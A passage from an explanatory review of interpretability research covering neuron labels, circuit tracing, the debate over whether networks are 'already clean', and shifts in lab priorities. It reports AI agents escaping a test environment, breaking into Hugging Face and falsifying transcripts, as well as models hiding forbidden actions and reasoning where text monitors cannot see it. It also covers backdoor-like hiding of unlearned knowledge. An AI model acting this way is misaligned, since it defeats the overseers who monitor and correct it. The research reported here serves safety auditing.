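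The clearest conflicts between labels and effects come from Arora and colleagues' study of harmful medical advice. They started from a prompt, found in earlier work at Transluce, that sometimes gets Llama to tell a confused user to take unidentified pills. They traced about 150 variants of it, divided the neurons into 20 groups, and measured how often the original prompt led to unsafe advice when they removed a group or doubled its activation:

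| Group's label | Unsafe when removed | Unsafe when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| (No change: 28% unsafe) | – | – |
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |
| Medical advice refusal | 30% | 46% |

"Pills safety redirect" behaves as its label suggests, since removing it made unsafe advice about three times as common. Two other groups behave contrary to their labels. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated unsafe advice, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" made unsafe advice more than twice as common, so strengthening that group to make the model safer would have backfired. Each figure comes from only 50 replies, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" also made 24% of them incoherent, but these effects are too large to be due to chance.

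The labels may still describe the profiles correctly. ADAG computes the profiles from the first token of the reply, whereas the steering changed the neurons at every position and the researchers judged the whole reply. A group could promote an opening typical of refusals and still lead to unsafe advice later. The simulator can't detect this, because it only tests whether a description predicts the profile.

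A group can also have a fitting label but no visible effect on the answer. For the sum 18 + 24, ADAG found a group labelled "sums near 42". Removing it left the model's answer at 42, with a probability of 93.8%, and neither removing nor doubling any other group changed the answer. Other neurons may have compensated, as the backup heads do in the name circuit. In Qwen3 32B, by contrast, removing a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" on the Dallas question from nearly 100% to 1%. Arora and colleagues describe it as a broad group for capitals, but its label would have given a researcher looking for the cause of "Austin" little reason to pick it.

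Such errors would be easier to catch if the score included the results of interventions. A simulator could use only a group's label to predict whether removing or doubling the group makes an answer more or less likely, and the prediction could be compared with the measured change. The label "Safety refusal trigger" would fail this test, however well its description predicts the profile.

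## From circuits for single tasks to a whole network, 2025–2026

A tested circuit explains one answer, or one narrow kind of answer. Many of the researchers who began this work wanted an account of what every part of the network does on any input. In late 2026, researchers at the start-up Goodfire argued that such an account is much closer than most of the field believes. Meanwhile, two leading interpretability teams moved away from that goal, towards problems they could help with sooner.

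### What a circuit for one prompt leaves out

The circuit that Arora and colleagues traced for the Dallas question contains 257 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Tracing more prompts brings in more neurons, but each circuit shows only what its neurons do on one prompt. A neuron that helps produce the answer "Austin" may do something unrelated when the model processes a line of code, and tracing more questions about capitals would not reveal that.

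Even a label for every neuron would not cover every input, because nobody can list all the inputs a model may receive. Labels usually come from ordinary text, so they are probably least reliable for unusual requests, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

Researchers also tend to drop weak activations, either with a threshold or by labelling neurons from their strongest examples. Whether this is safe depends on how the weak activations combine. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the logit of "Austin" and 1,000 others contribute 0.01 each. If the small contributions all have the same sign, they add up to 10 and outweigh the strong one. If their signs are random, they typically add up to only about 0.3.

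A complete list of neurons would still leave out attention. Attention heads determine which earlier positions a neuron receives information from, but RelP and Anthropic's attribution graphs both treat the attention weights as fixed. A researcher may know that a neuron responds to "Dallas" without knowing why a head brought "Dallas" to that position instead of another city in the text.

Circuits also overlap. The neurons that supply a state's capital may help answer questions about its history, and one circuit may suppress another. In a study of a single task, the task determines where the circuit ends, but a whole network has no predefined list of tasks. The LessWrong post *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear definition of where one circuit ends and another begins. It suggests grouping the parts that training tends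 to keep or discard together, but presents this as an incomplete answer.

### A second look at cats and cars

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata (2026) argues that he and much of the field misread the early evidence for superposition.

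That evidence included the neuron itself. He now thinks it responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Zoom In* had considered and rejected a common shape as the explanation. A V could plausibly link a cat's face to the front of a car, but it is less clear how it would explain the cat legs that also activate the neuron.

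Cammarata's other correction, which is more damaging to the old view, concerns a car neuron in *Zoom In* whose output went mostly to dog neurons. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing the car signal among the dog neurons so that later layers could retrieve it, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does. Superposition is only useful if the network can recover what it has mixed, so this circuit is not an example of it. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of none in the literature.

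He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but he reports that 99–100% are easily interpretable in the new version. He then varied the model's size by a factor of 300. If networks mixed unrelated concepts when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most incoherent neurons. He found that they had broader neurons instead, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. This is a fair test of the two theories, although "easily interpretable" is a matter of judgement. People can find a plausible theme in the top examples of almost any direction.

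Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises two more of Cammarata's findings. Layers that Cammarata reduced to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. The second finding would mean that much of the work on learned features had only recovered neurons that were already there.

For language models, the essay counts poles instead of neurons. In a gated MLP layer, a neuron's activation is a product of two terms:

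activation = SiLU(**g** · **h**) × (**u** · **h**)

Here **h** is the residual stream, **g** and **u** are two sets of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. When the first term is large, the second determines the sign, so the neuron can either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. The two signs, called the neuron's poles, can have different meanings, so Choi and colleagues had described them separately.

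Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so the last group amounts to some 65,000 to 130,000 poles. The automated labelling project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons in a much older model interpretable, by its most generous measure.

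Cammarata warns against treating the 90% figure as precise. It depends on whether a neuron's weaker, related responses count as separate jobs. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and further technology of the period. Cammarata treats these as offshoots of one job. He says his tools sometimes reported unrelated jobs that weren't there. For the Titanic neuron, the supposed extra job was often detecting that "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

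Cammarata explains most of the remaining variety by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each building on an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A weakness of this explanation is that a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, such as "do it yourself" to hammers and hammers to auctions. Watching a neuron during training can show whether it took the proposed steps, and Cammarata says the pattern held wherever he looked. Another check is whether a short description of the neuron predicts its activations.

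### Describing and testing neurons one at a time

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) carried out that check in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one more, the shared expert, is always on.

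The researchers set out three ways in which neurons could have proved to be the wrong units. They might rarely have a role of their own, they might be strongly active on inputs too varied for any short description, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they are active. The procedure tests all three:

1. At each token position, keep the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero. Measure how much worse the model's predictions become.
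2. For occasions on which a given neuron is strongly active, trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. This is the neuron's subcircuit.
3. Cluster the subcircuits into modes. Each mode is a set of occasions on which the neuron does the same job.
4. Have AI agents experiment on the neuron and write a description of it.
5. Give the description to another model. Test whether that model can recognise text that activates the neuron (detection), predict its activation token by token (simulation), and write new text that activates it (synthesis).

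The clustering step handles polysemantic neurons differently from earlier methods. *NeuronScope* clustered a language model's sentences about a neuron, so the number of meanings depended on their wording. Tigges and colleagues instead cluster what the neuron does in the network. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Researchers can test whether the same earlier neurons drive both modes and whether the same later neurons use them, without having to decide whether Colorado and tornadoes are one concept or two.

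Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one mode with by far the largest causal effect, though the researchers still class some as genuinely polysemantic. They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that these extreme activations are the easiest to describe.

Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. But a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024) made this point about sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* and recommended measuring the damage by how much training compute it undoes. For example, suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the other 0.3 shrinks with training compute C in proportion to C^−0.15. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058,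 which makes the model only as good as one trained with less than a third of the compute. Reasoning evidently suffered in particular, since Tigges and colleagues describe restoring it with "double-negative" activations, presumably those for which both terms of the gated product are negative.

Detection reached 95% accuracy against random text, but as with the 2023 scores, comparison with random text does little to expose descriptions that are too broad. The problem is worse for neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge correctly picks 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but also picks 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its choices are right.

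The simulation test is harder to pass because it measures the effect on the model's own predictions. Ablating a neuron raises the model's loss, and replacing its activations with simulated ones undoes part of that increase. The simulations undid 73% of what a perfect simulation could have undone. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, then 73% means undoing about 0.006. This result covers strong activations of single neurons. Testing an account of the whole network would require replacing every neuron with its simulation at once, and errors could then build up from layer to layer.

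In the synthesis test, the model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify a cause of the activation, much as feature visualisation did for image networks. An overly narrow description could still pass, because it only has to lead to one kind of strongly activating text.

### What a neuron adds

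Most work on labelling neurons starts from the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone of Anthropic's fellows programme and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic also looked at outputs. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Their example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description by Choi and colleagues, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John. The neuron is polysemantic in its inputs, but its contribution is the same each time, and later layers receive only that contribution. The finding therefore makes it easier to describe what neurons do to the rest of the network, but an explanation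 of why this one was active still has to cover both the tool and the Gospel writer.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If this holds generally, one description of an output can apply at many layers. They found that a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable, although explaining even one fact takes a long description.

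These results don't show that the residual stream is equally tidy. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers compress information using overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression more because it has to carry everything that earlier layers have computed, and compressing everywhere would cause too much interference. She also cites work by Goodfire that split MLP weights into separately active components and found fewer components than neurons.

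If she is right, Cammarata's main claim about neurons still holds, but the connections between them remain a problem. Two neurons may each have one clear function and still interfere with each other, because their output vectors overlap in the residual stream, which every later component reads. Attention heads also read from this stream, and a catalogue of neurons does not explain them.

### More neurons per token in larger models

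The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether they generalise across 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how few neurons one can keep per token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token grew by a factor of about 20:

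| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even a perfect set of labels would be far from an explanation. A set of 286,000 neurons contains about 41 billion pairs. If only one pair in a million had a connection that mattered, a full account of one predicted token would still include about 41,000 connections.

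The study doesn't show that the neurons of large models are harder to label. More neurons per token could mean that the neurons are more specific, as Cammarata expects of larger networks. Part of the increase may come from the method. Larger models start from a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute rise in loss, such as 0.058 from a starting loss of 2.0, compared with 0.087 from 3.0.

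The study also puts the headline figure in context. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Once it is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, which fits a shared expert of 512 neurons:

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 0.18

Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and then 12% are enough to stay within the same limit.

Another concern is that the router can make expert neurons look more selective than they are. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the text beforehand. This may not be true of the model Goodfire tested,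 where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model, and plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

### Critics, and Cammarata's reply

The essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays three criticisms from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and objected that the post gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda found the work interesting, but not important enough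 to change the overall view of interpretability much.

Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate probably measure different things, so they need not conflict. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain why a model wrote a particular paragraph. There is no agreed way to measure the share of a network that people understand, so 0.01% is best read as a judgement of how much work remains. The count of neurons per token supports that judgement.

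Potts's objection was stronger in October than a month later, when Tigges and colleagues published measurements. But they measured mostly what single neurons do, and the hard problems of attention, interactions and long outputs are still open. Cammarata conceded part of this, saying that some people had taken his claims too far, that his findings are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

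Some older evidence suggests that combinations of neurons do matter. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret. *Network Dissection* had shown that AlexNet's neurons are better units than random mixtures of them, so together the results suggest that the best units in AlexNet are particular mixtures of neurons. Cammarata could answer that he expects untidy neurons in old designs like AlexNet, so the comparison would have to be repeated on a modern network.

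Another objection is that a description that works on a sample of ordinary text may fail in situations that nobody expected. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but recalls that people wanted to reverse-engineer transformers because models can behave in new and harmful ways in just those situations, and researchers hoped to find such behaviour before it caused harm. The synthesis test partly answers this objection because it produces inputs outside the sample, but it looks for text that fits the description. To find the description's errors, a researcher would need to search for strongly activating text that doesn't fit it.

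### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether the development of advanced AI goes well. It picks those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures its progress by experiment.

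One reason was that the available methods were weak. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the team as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Those behaviours involve large models, complex environments, AI agents and long chains of written reasoning, whereas most circuits explain how a model predicts a single next word.

Henry illustrates the problem with an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found that they had succeeded in small ways in roughly 7% of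 those it evaluated. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the word "interpretability". The investigators had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't have used any method that reads its activations.

Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the previous year the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

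Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers need to establish why, which often depends on what a model was representing when it acted. They may be able to find that out without a description of the whole network.

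Neither announcement shows that complete reverse engineering is impossible. DeepMind's came almost a year before Goodfire's results, and Anthropic's describes a shift that had been under way for a year. Lindsey's team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction. But after putting great effort into decomposing networks, both teams concluded that other work would help sooner.

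### The case for continuing

The strongest argument for a full account comes from testingthewaters' concern about unexpected behaviour. A team can build detectors only for problems that someone has thought of. A catalogue of what a model's parts do might reveal others, provided the descriptions hold outside ordinary text.

Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* cites existing findings, including interpretable circuits and regular structure in activation space. The company has an obvious interest in interpretability succeeding. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That interest makes tests by outsiders, such as the planned labelling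 study, more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the measurements.

Work on neurons may also be closer to the laboratories' new priorities than it seems. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons for practical safety tasks. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training a second network or collecting labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

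A trained classifier is therefore usually still the better choice for a team that needs to monitor one known problem. Neurons had a clearer advantage when the researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for. For example, neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had deliberately hidden in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through a mechanism resembling a backdoor, and the neurons helped to show how this mechanism worked.
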